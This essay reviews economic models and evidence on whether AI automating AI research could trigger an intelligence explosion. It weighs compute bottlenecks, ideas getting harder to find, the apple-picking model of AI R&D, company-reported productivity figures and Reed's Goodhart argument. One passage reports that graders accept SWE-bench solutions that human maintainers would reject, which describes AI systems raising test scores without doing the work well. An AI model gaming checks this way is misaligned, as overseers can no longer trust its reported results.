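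It gives several reasons not to lower the estimate further. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early.

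Training a new model can also take months, which would seem to prevent doublings every few days. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could train a model with the equivalent of ten times as much computing power in a third of the time.

Forethought concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all AI research, but that nobody can be confident either way. Its final range for r supports the claim of uncertainty better than the claim that an explosion is likely. At an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at an r of 2, it takes about 30% less time.

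### Whether thinking can replace computing power

The largest uncertainty in that range is how much AI researchers could achieve without more computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which describes how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another.

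Suppose that thinking and computing power start out equally important, and automation multiplies the thinking by 100 while computing power stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2, effective research rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, effective research almost doubles, and no amount of extra thinking could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1, the condition already described. When σ is below 1, the shortage of computing power eventually cancels the benefit of a growing workforce. An explosion then requires each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would set it off. Their equation allows for this because it does not assume a fixed stock of ideas, but they find it implausible. A stock of ideas that grows with each discovery would therefore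 remove the bottleneck only if it grew extremely fast.

The estimate of σ is based on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. If one input becomes cheaper and firms spend a larger share of their budget on it, they are using it to replace the other. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and its share of spending rose. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means computing and staff can easily replace each other.

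But researchers may need experiments almost as large as the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Firms still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. When Whitfill and Wu count large experiments instead of calculations, they estimate σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

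The same spending can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of large experiments. The data are also too poor to show which conclusion is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that this assumption, which holds the number of large experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong.

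The assumption itself is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That makes the ratio of experiments to final training nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may define research differently.

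### Why harder ideas might cancel the gains

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the fishing-out effect makes an explosion unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad accepts that machines would avoid one cause of this decline, the time people need to learn a field. But he argues that fishing-out is a feature of the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with machines would not remove it.

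That is right, but it does not settle whether progress would slow, because r already allows for fishing-out. Thorstad's own example is the 18-fold rise in research effort on computer chips that Bloom and colleagues measured. That rise is just over four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. The transistor count therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold. Progress did not accelerate, because better chips did not do the research and firms had to hire more people. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, chips would have improved faster and faster, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

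Thorstad's stronger argument is that an explosion that leaves people far behind requires software to improve by several factors of ten, and a trend can change long before that. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the past well but predicted an infinite population in 2026. Similarly, r could be above 1 today and fall below it after a few doublings.

His pond contains a fixed stock of ideas. If each discovery added new ideas, as in Kauffman's adjacent possible, research would not have to become harder. But research productivity has fallen in many of the fields economists have measured, so if discoveries in those fields do add new ideas, they have not added enough to prevent the decline.

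Besides the fishing-out objection, Thorstad argues that the steps AI cannot speed up will hold back the rest, as slow testing does in other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which AI improves only some of the methods that go into a new system. Progress then comes in a spurt, which ends when the other methods become the bottleneck or the improved ones approach a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

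AI researcher François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argued for a ceiling in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, each able to put in the same total effort, and took the best discoveries they could within that limit. On average, the first achieved 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

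Chollet then imagined an AI that works faster as it learns more, while each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor. If the first discovery is worth 1 and each later one is worth half the one before, their total never exceeds 2, so the AI's speed can at most double after the first discovery. The tenth discovery is worth 1/512, and by then the AI progresses at about 0.4% of its initial rate. Chollet concluded that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless somebody gave it exponentially more computing power.

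His simulation supports the constant factor only loosely, since the second researcher achieved 39% as much as the first and the third 79% as much as the second. The ceiling comes from the finite number of discoveries, which he chose for illustration. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether an AI would stagnate slightly or far above human ability. Chollet allows that progress might be exponential at first.

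Chollet also anticipates the objection that new paradigms, such as quantum physics, open up discoveries outside the original pool. He answers that paradigms come from a finite pool too, and that finding a valuable new one gets harder in the same way. Like Wiggins, he treats a change of space as a search one level up, so the pool stays fixed only by assumption. He notes that with infinitely many discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. An AI that worked faster the more it knew would then improve exponentially, which is the opposite of his conclusion.

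### Which ideas are left

Thorstad's pond and Forethought's r both represent progress as a single quantity, so neither distinguishes between finding easy ideas and finding hard ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that this no longer fits AI research, where agents already find some kinds of improvement on their own but not others. They compare research to picking apples, and AI agents to a robot that is faster and cheaper than a person but can reach only the lower branches.

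Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the ideas and people can reach all of them. For each million dollars, agents search at a rate of 5 and people at a rate of 1. If A and H are the millions spent on agents and on people, the share of ideas left is

0.6 × e^(−5A − H) + 0.4 × e^(−H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Spending on agents shrinks the first term quickly but doesn't change the second, so agents alone can never pick the last 40%.

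It pays to switch from agents to people well before agents run out of ideas they can reach. At the start, agents find ideas three times as fast as people for the same money, because they search five times as fast but can reach only 60% of the ideas. After about $360,000 of spending on agents, only 10% of all ideas remain within their reach. People can also find the 40% that agents can't reach, so they have 50% left to search. Agents are five times as fast but have a fifth as many ideas left to find, so the next dollar finds as many ideas either way. After that, people find more ideas per dollar.

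| Total spent | Ideas left with agents only | Ideas left with people only | Ideas left with agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $360,000 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| $1 million | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| $2 million | 40% | 14% | 10% |
| $3 million | 40% | 5% | 4% |

People working alone would have needed about $690,000 to find half the ideas, so the agents save about $330,000. This saving happens only once, because each million dollars spent on people finds 63% of the remaining ideas both before and after the agents' turn. Suppose a new model that can reach 80% of the ideas at the same speed arrives just as research switches from agents to people. It cuts the share left from 50% to 25% before people become the better investment again, and each million dollars spent on them still finds 63% of what remains. Each new model thus gives research a jump rather than a lasting rise in speed, although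 frequent releases could make the jumps look like a smooth curve.

This also makes it hard to say how many researchers an agent is worth. An agent may do as much as a person does in a week, but a second week of running it adds much less because it has already found most of what it can. Cunningham and Shetty value the agents of March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

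Their best evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, and credited help from AI in only four of them. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each, one by calling a faster library and the other by merging two operations. Muon, a training method that a person invented for the contest, saved 21%. But these figures stop in early 2026, and later models may find ideas that are harder to reach.

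AI research on AI can accelerate itself if the ideas one model finds extend the reach of the next. Suppose that each 1% of all ideas found raises the next model's reach by one point. If each extra point gives access to another 1.2% of the ideas, the gains in reach are 1 point, then 1.2, then 1.44, and progress accelerates without human help. If each extra point gives access to only 0.8%, the gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and they total 5 points. The result therefore depends on how many ideas lie slightly beyond current models' reach, which nobody has measured.

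The apple tree holds a fixed stock of apples, and Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they leave out one way in which it might grow. A discovery by a person often creates easier problems for agents, such as tuning the new method. If every high apple that people picked exposed a few low ones, agents would always have something to do and could raise the speed of research permanently, even if their own reach never improved.

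### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether AI progress would already speed up even if the number of researchers and computers stayed the same. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

In this calculation, AI companies make training about three times as efficient each year while tripling their research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%.

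Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Research also requires computing power, so making engineers four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold.

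The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so it would not show a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would amount to 19% a point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% average.

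In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on more computers, though Whitfill and Cunningham expect this feedback to be slower.

This model, like Forethought's, does not assume that the stock of ideas is either fixed or growing. It bases the difficulty of finding ideas on recent history, when the number of researchers and the supply of computers were both growing fast. The threshold will rise if current methods are close to exhausted and fall if AI opens up new ones.

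AI companies could provide better numbers, and some have begun to publish their own. None of the following figures comes from an independent measurement.

| Company's own measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
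| How often Claude's choice of research step beat the human one | 50% (models of 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running its coding models | level of early 2026 | 100 times as much (July 2026) |

The first figure, from September 2026, attracted the most attention. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based its ratings on internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

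Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But they measure Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude produces it, so human review has already become a bottleneck.

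Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one test in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later, but it acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

### Whether the gains would reach other sciences

Even if AI research did accelerate itself, the AI might mainly become better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are necessary for AI research to accelerate itself. They think an acceleration would probably begin with tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

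Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that an AI shut inside a data centre could not become superintelligent in most fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In Reed's view, AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programming suits them because their training data contain the code itself, whereas for most other work the data contain only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from such data to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

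Reed argues that even algorithms that could learn from much less data would not help when the relevant data do not exist. He does not think an AI could simulate the data either, because it would already need to know how the part of the world it was simulating behaves. Without contact with that world, it could only raise its scores on tests, and the tests may be poor. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test.

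An isolated AI might instead invent a way to learn quickly from experience, then use it to master biology or business once released. Reed doubts this too, because the AI would need a wide range of real problems to tell which learning method was best.

This is the weakest step in his argument. An AI company could hold back the records of thousands of past experiments and test whether a new method learns from them faster than the old one. The test would be imperfect, but the AI would not have to work in every field first. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that a narrow system pursuing better benchmark scores might discover a much more efficient way of learning, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

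Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and most of his examples come from business, politics and board games. The claim is more convincing for drug research, which depends on new experiments, than for mathematics. His argument does not depend on whether the stock of ideas is fixed, because it concerns the evaluator. An endless supply of good ideas about Alzheimer's disease would not help an AI that could not find out which ones work.
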